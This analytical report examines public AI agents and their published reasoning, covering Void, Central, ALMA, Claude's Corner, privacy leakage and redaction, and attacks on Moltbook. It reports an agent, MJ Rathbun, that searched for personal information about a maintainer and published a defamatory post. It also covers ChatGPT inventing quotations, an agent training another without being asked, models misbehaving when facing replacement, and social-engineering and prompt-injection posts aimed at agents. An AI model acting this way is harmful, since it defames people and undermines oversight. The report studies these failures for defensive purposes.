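The Village gave reasonable warning of how groups of agents behave, but much less of what would push them into serious misconduct. The matches between the Village and OpenAI's report are also weaker evidence than they seem. Village staff picked them out after reading the report, with what they acknowledge was the benefit of hindsight, and their record is so large that it contains an example of almost anything. Publishing a list of predictions before the next company reports an incident would be a much better test.

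## Single agents with public thought feeds and journals

The AI Village has a staff, a shared chat and a website built for spectators. Most other public agents have a single operator, often someone running the agent as a side project, who has to decide what to put online. The cases below differ mainly in how much of that decision the operator leaves to the agent. Void and Central are agents on Bluesky that publish their memories. ALMA is a Claude agent with a website and no set task. Claude's Corner is a newsletter that Anthropic gave to a retired model. MJ Rathbun was a coding agent that used its blog to attack a volunteer programmer in February 2026.

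| Case | What goes online | Who selects it | Who checks it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Void and Central | Void's memories, reasoning and tool calls; several kinds of note by Central | Software for Void's reasoning and tool calls, the agents for their notes | Apparently nobody |
| ALMA | Session logs and essays | The agent | Apparently nobody |
| Claude's Corner | Essays | The model writes, and Anthropic sets the prompt and can veto | Anthropic's staff |
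| MJ Rathbun | Blog posts, code and comments | The agent | Nobody, by the operator's account |

### Void's public records

Cameron Pfiffer, a developer who writes as Cameron, built the agent Void while applying for a job at Letta, a company that makes software for agents with long-term memory. Void talks to people on Bluesky, where it had about 1,800 followers and 38,000 posts by January 2026. *ATProtocol is good infrastructure for AI collective intelligence* (Cameron, 2026) gives two dates for Void's start, early 2024 and June 2025. The later date is more likely, since the essay also mentions running such agents for about seven months.

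Bluesky runs on AT Protocol, a set of technical rules that other social networks can also use. Each account has a public repository of small records, and each post is one record. Developers can create new types of record by publishing a template, called a lexicon, that lists what each record contains. Void's software uses this feature to publish the agent's memories, reasoning and tool calls alongside its posts.

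Suppose someone asks Void about a new app. The software passes the question and the surrounding conversation to the model, which might search Void's long-term memory for earlier discussions of the app and then write a reply. Whenever Void posts, it must also store a memory. The reply, the reasoning, the search and the new memory are each saved as a different type of record. Anyone can look up an account's records of one type, so a researcher could collect all of Void's memory searches without reading its posts. Anyone can also watch for new records on the "firehose", a live stream of everything accounts on the network publish.

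The reasoning records are probably summaries, because Void was running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro when Cameron wrote the essay, and Google doesn't give developers the raw reasoning text. Some of Void's other notes may be private. *void*, the guide to the project's code, describes notes on Void's personality and the people it talks to, and daily, monthly and yearly journals, but Cameron lists only memories, reasoning and tool calls among the public records.

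The guide also shows that Void's software discards notifications of likes and reposts and doesn't pass on news of new followers. Void gets only mentions, replies and quotations. It could still see signs of its popularity when it searches the network, but it gets no running count of likes, reposts or followers that it might try to increase. Other operators could easily take the same precaution.

Publishing the reasoning has revealed things that posts alone might not have. Cameron found a passage in which Void described its conversations with Grunt, a newer agent, as a deliberate attempt to train it, though nobody had asked Void to do so. According to the guide, when the software condensed old conversations to save space, the results of past memory searches could act as new instructions and "hijack" Void's replies. Someone with the search records could have traced a strange reply to an old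 memory, but a follower would have seen only the reply.

### What Central left out

In January 2026 Cameron started Central, gave it two essays on public reasoning, and let it build its own record types. The most unusual are its hypothesis records. In one, Central proposes that patterns in the firehose can predict collective behaviour, lists the evidence so far and gives a confidence level of 60%. If Central keeps these records up to date, readers could later check whether its 60% guesses come true about 60% of the time. They couldn't do this with diary entries that express confidence without a number. Central also wrote what Cameron calls a telepathy tool, a program that reads other agents' published thoughts, including Void's.

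Central built most of the record types Cameron wanted, but at first it had none for tool calls, which Cameron considers the most important thing to monitor. There is no sign that Central was hiding anything, but an agent that designs its own public record can leave out a whole category of information, beyond what its redaction rules remove. Readers who see thousands of thoughts and memories may not notice the omission.

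### Cameron's case for public reasoning

Cameron expects large numbers of agents to work together eventually and would rather they did it in public. If two agents communicate through a private connection, outsiders can't tell that they are cooperating. On AT Protocol, their messages leave records that researchers can study and communities can act on, for example by blocking an agent.

The second part of the argument is about reputation. An account keeps its permanent identifier when it moves to another company's servers, so its history moves too. An agent that deceives someone would risk losing trust built up over months. Cameron also hopes that other operators will adopt Void's norms, which include "Store reasoning publicly", being open about being an agent, not optimising for engagement and not lying about capabilities. Despite the norm of openness, some people have argued with Void without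 realising that it was an agent.

Cameron raises several problems with this argument. An agent may keep its good reputation after its operator changes the model or stops maintaining it. A manipulator could run a helpful agent for two years before using it to steer conversations. Agents that outsiders can easily read are also easier to interfere with, so less readable agents may outcompete them.

Agents can also build on one another's mistakes. One agent posts a small error, a second trusts it and adds detail, and a third cites both as if they were independent sources. Cameron suggests using agents based on different models, because their errors are less likely to coincide. That may help with errors that come from training, but it didn't help in the AI Village, where agents based on different models all relied on the same false message and searched for o3's imaginary mailing list.

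Cameron's main concession is that public posts become harder to monitor as the number of agents grows. The essay suggests that a person can read every post by 10 agents, but that 10,000 agents would require software tools and a million would require AI to monitor AI. With a billion, everything would be visible but nobody would understand it. Cameron therefore calls transparency "necessary but not sufficient".

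It seems optimistic to expect anyone to read everything these agents publish. If Void wrote its 38,000 posts in about seven months, it averaged roughly 180 a day. Ten agents at that rate would produce 1,800 posts a day, which would take seven and a half hours to read at 15 seconds each, not counting their memories, reasoning and tool calls. So public reasoning is mostly useful to people who already have a question and can search for the answer, as Willison did after the email to Rob Pike.

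The word "necessary" is also doubtful. Oversight needs records, but an auditor could examine private ones. Publishing them adds the chance that someone the operator would never have chosen as an auditor will read them. That matters most when the operator is the problem, or when agents from several operators interact and no single auditor has access to all of them.

### ALMA and the problem of selection

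ALMA is a Claude agent whose maker, a software developer in Germany, gave it $100 in cryptocurrency, a Twitter account, an email address and control of a computer, but no task. It runs on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model operate a computer by itself. It has 24 sessions a day, four on Anthropic's larger Opus model for planning and 20 on the smaller Sonnet for daily work. The maker says they never talk to it directly.

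Although ALMA had "no task," it began with some guidance about what sort of character to be, unless its maker removed OpenClaw's default personality file. That file includes an invitation for the agent to rewrite it.

In its first five days, ALMA wrote essays, got to know other agents on Twitter and replied to an article that criticised OpenClaw. It then looked into how to donate cryptocurrency and sent about $40 to a children's hospital in Uganda. In an episode its maker particularly likes, ALMA nearly made a donation at midnight just to prove that it could do something, then decided to wait until morning and do research first.

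The maker describes ALMA as fully logged in public, but also says the agent writes its own logs and chooses what to publish. A reader who finds no rash purchases on the website therefore can't conclude that ALMA made none.

Choosing which sessions to publish can mislead readers even when every entry is true. Suppose that in 12 of the 120 sessions in those five days, ALMA was about to spend money hastily. It stopped itself in six and went ahead in the other six. If its website describes all six cases of restraint but only one of the hasty purchases, readers will think it stops itself six times out of seven, when it actually does so half the time. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because the agent may pick the sessions that make the best stories, and its maker may then repeat the best of those.

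The donation itself is easier to check, because cryptocurrency transfers appear on a public ledger that ALMA doesn't control. No such record exists for the midnight change of mind. With an automatic list of all 120 sessions, including their times and the tools ALMA used, readers could count the sessions that had no published entry. They could also look for a payment page that ALMA had opened at midnight and then closed, though the list wouldn't prove that the change of mind happened.

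### Claude's Corner

Claude Opus 3 writes its newsletter when Anthropic's staff prompt it, and they post the results by hand, so it isn't acting as an autonomous agent. The newsletter is still a useful comparison because it is a public journal that people check before publication.

Anthropic retired Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, after structured conversations about the model's view of its retirement, which it calls retirement interviews. Opus 3 expressed interest in sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works" outside its usual work of answering people. Staff suggested a blog, and it agreed. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* announced weekly essays for at least three months. Staff would read each essay before publication but not edit it, and would need a strong reason to veto anything. They also planned to try different prompts, some with almost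 no guidance and others with earlier essays or news.

Staff may not edit the essays, but they can influence them through the prompt. Readers also wouldn't know about a veto unless Anthropic announced it. They would need the prompt for each essay and the number of drafts staff rejected to know what Opus 3 tends to write about on its own.

Anthropic's main reason for the newsletter is that it doesn't know whether its models have moral status, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake. It thinks recording their preferences, and acting on them when this takes little effort, is a sensible precaution. In a trial interview that Anthropic described earlier, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement but asked for a standard interview process and more support for users who had grown attached to particular models. Another reason is safety, because some Claude models had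 misbehaved in fictional tests when they faced replacement, and a gentler retirement might make this less likely.

The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports these reasons skeptically. It argues that vulnerable people already see chatbots as conscious, and that a company encourages this belief when it writes about a model's wellbeing or gives it a newsletter. It calls this a gamble with people's mental health for the sake of marketing, and cites OpenAI's GPT-4o as a warning. Doctors had linked that model to psychotic episodes, and its retirement drew petitions with more than 20,000 signatures.

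The comparison is loose, because GPT-4o talked privately with each user and flattered them, while a newsletter sends everyone the same essay. The complaint about presentation is stronger. Reletter's *Claude Opus 3*, an entry in a directory of newsletters, reproduces Opus 3's profile, where it offers to explore "the subjective experience of being artificial" and adds "Views my own". According to a notice on one essay, Opus 3 doesn't speak for Anthropic. The notice tells readers whose opinions they are getting, but not that it is an open question whether Opus 3 has any experience to describe.

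Anthropic got publicity, whatever its motives were. But it also admits that the interviews are an imperfect guide to what a model prefers, which it had little reason to do if it wanted only publicity.

The newsletter seems to have appeared less often than Anthropic planned. About two months after the launch, the directory Reletter listed three issues, including an introduction to the project. A weekly schedule would have produced eight or nine, though Reletter may have missed some. The latest issue it listed was an essay about authenticity and purpose.

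### How MJ Rathbun came to attack a maintainer

Matplotlib is a free charting library for the programming language Python, with about 130 million downloads a month. Volunteers maintain it and decide which changes to accept. After a surge of poor AI-written contributions, they began requiring every submission to involve a human who understood the code.

In February 2026 a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a change that would make the library slightly faster. Willison noted at the time that the account was responding to a request labeled "Good first issue", which projects use for simple jobs that suit newcomers. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, closed the proposal. According to Mossdorf, in *WTF*, Shambaugh's explanation cited the agent's own website. To that extent the agent's openness had worked, because it helped a maintainer see that he was dealing with an AI agent.

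The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, then looked through Shambaugh's past contributions and searched the web for personal information about him. It published a post of about 1,100 words, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", and linked to it in the discussion of its code. As Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the post accused him of prejudice, attributed his decision to insecurity and presented invented details as facts. A second post listed lessons from the dispute, including "Blog posts create permanent documentation of bad behavior". The agent later apologised in the discussion and on its blog, but the first post stayed online and the agent kept submitting code to other projects.

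Several days later its operator came forward anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. They had told it to set up a website and blog often, so that they "could just read what it was doing" and not have to deal with messages. When it told them about comments on its code, they usually told it to answer for itself. They said they had not asked for an attack or read the post before it went up. When the agent reported the angry reaction, they replied "you should act more professional". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* points out that they never explained why they left it running for six days after the attack.

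The blog was therefore the operator's main way of supervising the agent, and it let the public see the agent's mistakes at least as early as the operator did. The operator could have learned just as much about the agent's work from a private page, which would not have exposed Shambaugh. The case also shows that a public journal gives an agent a way to affect people, as well as a record of its work. An agent with a blog can choose a target, write for an audience and send people the link, while a program that copies reasoning to a website only reveals what the agent was thinking.

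The Decoder reports that about a quarter of the people who commented on the affair sided with the agent. The news site Ars Technica then covered it in an article that included made-up quotations from Shambaugh. His blog blocks AI programs, and he guesses that the journalists asked ChatGPT for quotations and that it made some up when it couldn't open the page. Ars Technica admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations and retracted the article. People who block AI programs from their websites may thus make it harder to get their side of a story across, since reporters and employers increasingly use those programs to look things up.

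### What GitHub's records could settle

The blog discussed at length why Shambaugh had rejected the code, but it was almost useless for finding out why the agent had attacked him. GitHub's public history of the agent's account, which neither the agent nor its operator wrote, was better evidence. Shambaugh collected this history with another programmer's help and found that the account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. The attack appeared eight hours into that stretch.

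A person could hardly have kept that up, so the history is good evidence that an agent was running. It is much weaker evidence that nobody told the agent to attack, since a single short message would have been enough. In the Casualty Actuarial Society interview *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh says that the attack took only one or two of the 59 hours and that someone could have been steering part of the time.

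Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted without direction at 75%, that the operator ordered or approved the attack at 20%, and that a person wrote it while pretending to be an AI at 5%. The apology and the absence of further attacks count against a deliberate prank. But the operator is anonymous, waited six days to come forward and may have invented the whole account. Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* described the early coverage as too credulous. Shambaugh's odds are a reasonable summary of the evidence, but they are the judgement of one person, who was the target of the attack.

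The operator's messages to the agent would have settled most of this. A complete action log would include them, but GitHub's history covers only activity on GitHub.

The history of the agent's personality file would also have helped. OpenClaw agents read a file called SOUL.md at the start of each session and can edit it. MJ Rathbun's version called the agent a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to "have strong opinions" and not to let humans or AI "bully or intimidate" it. It also said "Don't be an asshole". Some lines contain spelling mistakes that suggest a human writer, while others read like AI text. The operator couldn't say when two of the most combative lines had appeared, so it is unclear whether the agent drifted towards aggression by itself or the operator had largely invited it.

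The agent published its own copy of the file, which matched the operator's apart from several missing lines at the end. The agent's copy adds little evidence, because the operator could also post to the blog. If the software had automatically saved dated copies where neither the agent nor the operator could alter them, those copies would have shown when each line appeared. Such a file is short and rarely contains other people's secrets, so an operator can publish its history far more easily than a year of the agent's reasoning.

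The affair is also a hard case for Cameron's argument about reputation. Shambaugh thinks agents break the system that keeps people honest, because an agent is "ephemeral, editable, and can be endlessly duplicated". Cameron thinks a permanent identity deters bad behaviour. Both can be right about different agents. Void has a long history to lose, which matters if its operator cares about it. MJ Rathbun was new. Its account has since gone quiet, but its operator could start another agent under a different name. A public history puts pressure on an operator only if they want to keep the account or people know who they are.

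### What an agent's statements about itself can show

Readers can often check an agent's claims about things outside itself, such as a donation or a rejected proposal. Its statements about its own motives and feelings are harder to use as evidence. MJ Rathbun's apology shows that the agent could produce an apology after a bad reaction, but the absence of further attacks is better evidence of whether its behaviour changed.

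An agent can also be wrong about its own circumstances. In a later comment, MJ Rathbun wrote that it had been deployed by "MJ (crabby-rathbun)", which was its own name. It also said it had received guidance to work things out with maintainers and not to waste tokens on arguments. The operator remembered telling it only to be more professional. The two accounts agree that the guidance came after the attack, but they may not be independent, because the agent knew what the operator had told it. Shambaugh gave the comment little weight.

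An agent's self-description often repeats what its operator has already written. Void wrote the guide to its own code, where it calls itself a "continuously evolving digital consciousness". But Cameron had set it up as an experiment in digital personhood, so such language is to be expected whether or not it is true. Cameron doesn't much value the discussions about consciousness that Void inspires. MJ Rathbun was more cautious about its personality file, writing "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me."

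The same problem affects what retired models write about retirement. Opus 3 told Anthropic that it was "at peace" with being retired. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026), an unfinished essay on behalf of the research group Anima Labs, treats such statements as serious evidence and argues that many older Claude models are strongly averse to being retired. It quotes Claude Opus 4 describing "a tightening" at the thought of ending. Newer models object less, and Starlight suspects that they have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic. That might be so, but almost nothing a model could say would count against the theory if objections are evidence of distress and calm is evidence of damage.

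A more useful test is whether the model's statements stay the same when the circumstances change. Anthropic acknowledges that a model's answers in these interviews can depend on the context and on how much it trusts the company. Staff could ask Opus 3 about its retirement several hundred times, using friendly, hostile and neutral prompts, and publish all the answers. If it said it was at peace in nearly all of them, readers would know that it had a stable tendency to say so, though not that it felt anything. If its answers followed the tone of the prompt, a moving essay about its retirement would mostly be evidence of how it was prompted.

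## Private information in reasoning traces and the limits of redaction

Void, Central and ALMA all post text that apparently nobody checks first. Much of what an agent knows came from other people, and its reasoning tends to repeat that information. When the history society's agent decides whether to mention in a reply that a member is going into hospital, it will probably write that fact in its reasoning. Even if the reply leaves it out, anyone who reads the reasoning will learn it.

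### Why reasoning contains more than the answer

In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in 13 downloadable models, eight of them reasoning models. For the main test, they invented 20 people with 26 personal details each, such as age and health conditions, and eight situations, such as booking a restaurant or a doctor's appointment. In each of the 4,160 questions, they gave the model one person's whole profile and asked whether it should share one detail in one of the situations. They instructed the model to use placeholders for the real details in its reasoning.

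The models mostly did not follow this instruction. DeepSeek-R1 used a placeholder in about 5% of its reasoning traces, and the others in about 1% or fewer. Real details appeared in 19% to 78% of traces, depending on the model, with six of the eight models between 49% and 55%. The researchers read 100 traces that contained private details. In about three quarters of them, the model had simply restated the detail it was asked about. For example, when asked whether to share someone's age, it would write the age down before reasoning about whether to share it.

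Green and colleagues then made three of the models reason for longer by inserting phrases like "But, wait" whenever a model was about to stop. When they raised the length from 175 to 1,050 tokens, the share of answers that protected private details rose by about 10 percentage points, but the share of traces that contained such details rose by about 12. OpenAI found that models that reason for longer are easier to monitor, so an operator who publishes longer traces gives readers better evidence but also exposes more of other people's private details.

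The problem also affects people who never spoke to the model. Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, gave models invented records of three people, told them which person was logged in, and forbade them to pass on anything about the other two. Depending on the model, 3% to 49% of complete replies contained protected information in the reasoning but not in the final answer. Olmo 3 7B Think copied protected records into up to 32% of its replies to questions unrelated to personal data. An extra instruction not to repeat personal data in the reasoning made no significant difference for any model.

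These rates apply most directly to operators who run downloadable models and publish the raw text. Neither experiment tested providers' summaries, which might leave a name out or keep it.

### Teaching models to leave private details out

Better models may be more likely to follow instructions to keep personal data out of their reasoning. *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts* (2026) found that prompts helped stronger reasoning models do this, while weaker ones needed further training.

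In *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026) trained six small models to follow instructions about how to reason, such as using bullet points or writing in the voice of Albert Einstein. Although the training had nothing to do with privacy, most of the models followed a privacy rule more often afterwards. On a test that involved guarding passwords, Qwen 3 14B's privacy score rose from 41 to 93 out of 100. But its accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 45% to 28%, and the smallest model became worse at guarding passwords. Puerto and colleagues think their small training set partly explains these declines.

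Green and colleagues replaced private details in the finished reasoning before the models wrote their answers. This made the answers about 8 points less useful on average. An operator can avoid this loss by redacting only the copy for publication, after the agent has acted on the original.

A model trained to control its reasoning so that it can leave out names on request can probably leave out its motives too. GPT-6 Astra's greater control might well keep members' names out of a public feed, but it would also give readers less reason to trust the reasoning that remained.

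### Memory that several agents share

Agents also put private details in the notes and messages they leave for one another. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) used 1,000 invented tasks from healthcare, finance, law and business, in which one agent assigned work to others, to measure how often sensitive details appeared where the task didn't require them. The rate was 27.2% in final outputs, 46.7% in shared memory and 68.8% in messages between agents. The models tested are now old, and the count is strict because it includes details that never left the system. An operator who published the memories and messages would make those details public.

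A detail can be appropriate to share with one reader but not another. An agent scheduling a meeting needs to know that someone is busy from 10 to 11, but not that they are seeing a doctor. In *PiSAs*, Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 265 workplace tasks with this kind of distinction. With memory, the agents were better at using only the facts that suited the task, but they also exposed more facts to users who had no right to see them.

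General lessons are safer to share. In *Federation over Text* (2026), agents exchanged condensed reasoning, and a model that tried to reconstruct the original requests from it recovered no identifying information. Methods that shared raw reasoning reproduced much of the original problems. The history society could probably publish its agent's note that the calendar is more reliable than the events page, but not the note about who is in hospital.

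### How Central removes secrets

Redaction means removing secrets or personal data from a record before release. *Livestreaming to ATProtocol*, Central's instructions on skills.sh, describes a simple version. After the agent runs a command or edits a file, a small program prepares a record of the action, unless it was routine, such as a status check. When the agent stops, a second program collects any unposted messages and reasoning. Both programs search the text for five patterns, replace whatever matches, and post the result.

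Two patterns match "API_KEY" or "PASSWORD" followed by an equals sign or a colon, and remove the text that follows. An API key is a code that lets a program use an online service. A third pattern removes whatever follows "Bearer", which often comes before an access code. The last two match strings that start with "sk-" or "ghp_", as many keys for AI services and GitHub do.

| Text in the agent's reasoning | What the rules do |
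|---|---|
| MAIL_API_KEY=q7Rt29xB | Remove it |
| The mail key is q7Rt29xB | Publish it |
| The website password is heron42 | Publish it |
| Mrs Hale goes into hospital on 9 October | Publish it |

The rules work well on settings files, which have a fixed format, but less well on reasoning, which is mostly ordinary sentences. For example, the pattern for "sk-" keys stops at the next hyphen. Anthropic's keys start with "sk-ant-api03-", so in an ordinary sentence the rule would remove only "sk-ant" and leave the rest to be published, and anyone could restore the missing part. Operators who copy these rules should test them on made-up keys first.

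Central's instructions are stricter for commands. A command can contain a password or a private file name, so the program publishes only a short description of it. This is sensible, but the model writes the description, so the published action log depends partly on the model's own account. If the agent deleted the society's mailing list and described the command as tidying old files, readers would see only that description.

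### What filters miss

Some sensitive text has no recognisable format. According to the *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026), users pasted the names of internal computers, storage areas and similar systems into 1,758 of 230,935 agent sessions. Such names are useful to an intruder, but a filter that looks for keys won't detect them.

In *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026), Ahrend, Eder and colleagues compared how well filters caught eleven kinds of invented personal data in text from six models. Pattern rules caught only 41%, partly because none covered names, sexes, job titles or employers. GLiNER2, a small model that finds names and similar items, caught 56%. Claude Opus, reading the text as a judge, caught 85% but did badly on DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning.

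Even a much better filter would leave some secrets in a large archive. Suppose a group of agents publishes 1.14 million turns, about three times the number of computer actions Gemini 2.5 Pro has taken in the AI Village. If one turn in 1,000 contains a secret, the archive contains 1,140 secrets.

| Filter | Share caught | Secrets left |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed, very good | 99% | about 11 |
| Claude Opus as judge | 85% | about 170 |
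| GLiNER2 | 56% | about 500 |
| Pattern rules | 41% | about 670 |

The last three rows are only a rough guide, because Ahrend and colleagues measured personal data, and pattern rules catch keys more reliably than personal data. The assumed rate of one in 1,000 may be too low. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) found private items in 0.3% of 315,320 reasoning blocks, and in 4.9% of the 6,708 publicly shared sessions those blocks came from.

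A person could check whatever the filter flags, but filters also flag harmless text. If this one wrongly flagged 1% of the clean turns, the reviewer would have to read about 12,500 turns, and only 1,129 of them would contain a real secret. At a minute each, that would take more than 200 hours, and the reviewer still would not see the 11 secrets the filter missed.

Asking an agent to redact its own log can leak more private information. Panfilov and colleagues found that the agent's reasoning about what to remove often repeats the secrets. They advise publishers to remove all reasoning if the agent has handled anything private.

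An agent's actions can also reveal secrets that don't appear in the text. In *AgentTell* (2026), agents learned something private about a user and then had to choose between pages on another website. In 1,383 sessions, the agent wrote in its notes that it would not share what it had learned, but in 784 of these its choice revealed the secret. One agent promised not to reveal which subscription the user had and then opened the help guide for that subscription. A published action log would include that click, even if every mention of the subscription were removed.

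A refusal can also reveal private information. When asked in Otroshi Shahreza's test whether someone had a mental health diagnosis, the model Qwen3 32B refused to answer for 75% of the people who had one and 25% of those who didn't. If the two groups are the same size, a refusal means a 75% chance that the person has a diagnosis.

Readers can also infer private information by combining entries that are harmless on their own. Suppose the society's agent asks a surveyor for a quote on Monday, looks up the rules on selling a charity's property on Wednesday, and books a hall for a special meeting on Friday. Anyone who reads all three entries can guess that the society plans to sell its building, but a filter that checks one entry at a time would find nothing to remove.

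### Why a public copy cannot be recalled

Anyone can download Central's records with an ordinary web request, and the skills.sh page gives the addresses to use. If the operator later deletes a record, people who have already copied it still have it.

The owner of a leaked key can limit the damage by cancelling it, which isn't possible with a leaked diagnosis or home address. But research cited in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) found that many keys and passwords on GitHub still worked long after their owners had exposed them. Agents have since posted what look like working keys on the social network Moltbook, according to *Agents in the Wild* (2026).

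An archive of reasoning can form without anyone setting out to publish a feed, as has happened on GitHub. GitHub runs coding agents for its users and, for public projects, displays the logs on a page anyone can visit. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa et al., 2026) collected 635,886 of these sessions from 40,565 popular projects without asking the developers. The sessions were already public, and GitHub's policies allow people to collect public data. But the website shows only a shortened log, and the researchers used an undocumented interface to get the full one, with prompts, reasoning and the results of tool calls. A developer who had looked at the web page could easily have underestimated how much was public.

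Richards and colleagues kept only usernames, ID numbers and join dates in the dataset's table of users, but they describe no similar cleaning of the logs. They offer the dataset for download under a licence that lets anyone copy and republish it with credit. They left out projects that had already disappeared, but a developer who deletes a project now can't remove it from copies that other people have downloaded.

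Asking permission produces a smaller and less representative collection. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) used only sessions from developers who had chosen to install a public logging tool, and collected almost 18,000. Richards and colleagues argue that this method favours sessions that went well, while public logs also include the failures. This is a drawback of relying on consent, because much of what outsiders hope to learn from a public record comes from failures.

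### People who never agreed to appear

Developers can choose whether to use GitHub's agents, but people who write to an agent, or whom others mention to it, often have no such choice. People who receive unsolicited email from an agent, as Rob Pike did, don't have one either.

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable living person, which includes most emails that people send under their own names. An operator needs a legal basis to publish them, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the person's own interests don't outweigh. Health information has stricter rules, and an operator would usually need explicit consent to publish it.

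The law exempts purely personal activities, but a public feed is unlikely to qualify. In the 2003 Lindqvist case, decided under an earlier law, the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a Swedish parish volunteer who had written on a web page that a colleague had hurt her foot and was working half-time for medical reasons. The court held that the exemption didn't cover a page anyone could read. The history society would be in much the same position if its agent's reasoning mentioned a member's hospital stay.

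El Yagoubi and colleagues cite Article 25 of the GDPR, which requires organisations to build data protection into their systems and to use only the personal data they need. Article 25 also prohibits them from making personal data accessible by default to an indefinite number of people without the individual's intervention. It is hard to see how a feed could meet this requirement if it publishes all of an agent's reasoning except what a filter catches.

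People can also ask an organisation to erase their data in some circumstances. If it has published the data, it must take reasonable steps to tell others processing the data about the request. The organisation may not know who they are, and it can't make every one of them comply.

*Who Remembers What?* (2026) recommends that systems with shared memory get a user's consent before sharing what they learned from that user, and let the user inspect and delete it. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a study that replays people's coding sessions, lets participants read what they would upload before they agree. It also replaces each sensitive detail with its own placeholder, used wherever that detail appears, so the text still makes sense. In a public feed, though, a consistent placeholder would let readers connect everything the agent wrote about one person, and a few entries might be enough to identify them.

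Even this careful procedure involves asking only the session's owner for permission. The society could ask its members for permission when they join, but a member can't consent on behalf of the neighbour mentioned in her email.

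## Leaks and manipulation where agents meet the public

A public feed exposes the agent as well as the people it deals with. Readers can learn the agent's beliefs, goals and probable next actions. If they can also reply, and the software passes their replies to the model, strangers can put their own text into its prompt.

Together, these make manipulation easier. Suppose the history society's agent publishes its note that the calendar is more reliable than the events page. Someone who wants to send members to the wrong hall then knows that a false calendar invitation is more likely to work than an email. If the attempt fails, the agent's published reasoning may show why. Suppose a fraudster can impersonate any of five officers, send the request in four ways and give three different reasons for it, and only one combination will convince the agent. Without explanations, finding it could take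 60 attempts. If the agent publishes one thing that looked wrong each time it refuses, ten attempts are always enough. A real agent would probably fall for more than one combination, but its explanations would still save the fraudster work.

### Secrets that agents posted on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents modelled on Reddit, opened on 28 January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote, while people are only supposed to watch. Many of the agents run on OpenClaw, which prompts them every few hours to read the site and decide whether to write something. The AI Village could close its chat when visitors' messages distracted the agents, but Moltbook can't block text from strangers without defeating its purpose, which is for agents to read each other's posts.

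*Agents in the Wild* examined 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments by 27,269 agents over nine days. According to the project's web page, agents leaked 25,376 sensitive items. The paper calls these only "potential security issues", and they include several things that aren't leaks.

| What the search matched | Matches | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of system prompts or personality files | 6,128 | 2,119 |
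| Software settings | 5,818 | 728 |
| Attempts to manipulate other agents | 5,105 | 1,605 |
| Numerical internet addresses | 3,521 | 193 |
| Internal web addresses | 3,109 | 282 |
| File locations | 1,036 | 397 |
| Text that looks like an API key | 572 | 101 |
| Hidden instructions | 87 | 58 |

More than 5,000 of the matches are attacks on other agents. One agent produced 8,118 matches, nearly a third of the total, and a post could count as a match just for mentioning SOUL.md, the personality file. The most serious leaks are the 572 possible keys, some of which may not work. They came from 101 agents, or about one in 270.

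*The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate scan of 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments from Moltbook's first 12 days. Software that masks personal data and secrets changed 0.47% of the text fields. It found, among other things, API keys, passwords and lists of words that let anyone who reads them restore a cryptocurrency wallet and empty it.

### How common attacks were

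*Agents in the Wild* also used lists of words and patterns to look for seven kinds of attack, and found 15,915 matches. Social engineering, which here means persuasion such as posts urging agents to free themselves from their safety rules, made up 31.9% of the matches. Prompt injection made up only 3.7%. The paper concludes that social engineering "far outperforms" prompt injection, but these percentages are shares of attempted attacks and don't show which attacks worked.

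The comparison also depends on how attacks are labelled. Of the matches, 61.5% were "API injection", which seems to mean posts containing ready-made commands for a website's programming interface. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) counts such commands as prompt injection. By that definition, prompt injection would make up about 65% of the attacks, twice the share of social engineering.

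For *When Agents Talk* (2026), the AI security company 10a Labs used a language model to sort 228,684 posts from the site's first 17 days into benign and harmful. The model classed 18.28% of the posts as harmful. Of all posts, 3.7% were classed as toxic, 12.88% as manipulative and 1.48% as malicious, with a few harmful posts left unsorted. Staff checked about 400 posts by hand. They disagreed with the model most often about manipulation, and they warn that this category may include too much.

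The malicious posts matter most to an operator. They included requests for agents' keys and instructions to install untrusted add-ons, send traffic through a stranger's server or run commands on their owners' computers. Many of the other harmful posts were spam. Two accounts, probably run by one person, posted 7,179 messages on 31 January, including 4,999 in a single minute. If the model flagged all these messages, they make up about a sixth of the harmful posts.

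| Study | What it examined | How it classified | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agents in the Wild* | Posts and comments, 9 days | Words and patterns | 15,915 attacks, 3.7% of them prompt injection |
| *When Agents Talk* | Posts, 17 days | A language model, with a sample checked by hand | 18.28% of posts harmful |
| Gautam and colleagues | Posts, 78 days | 11 patterns | 0.35% of posts contain prompt injection |

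The 31.9% and 18.28% figures aren't comparable, because one is a share of attacks and the other a share of posts. The studies also counted different things as harmful. A post full of flattery might count as manipulative under 10a Labs' model but match none of the patterns in the other two studies.

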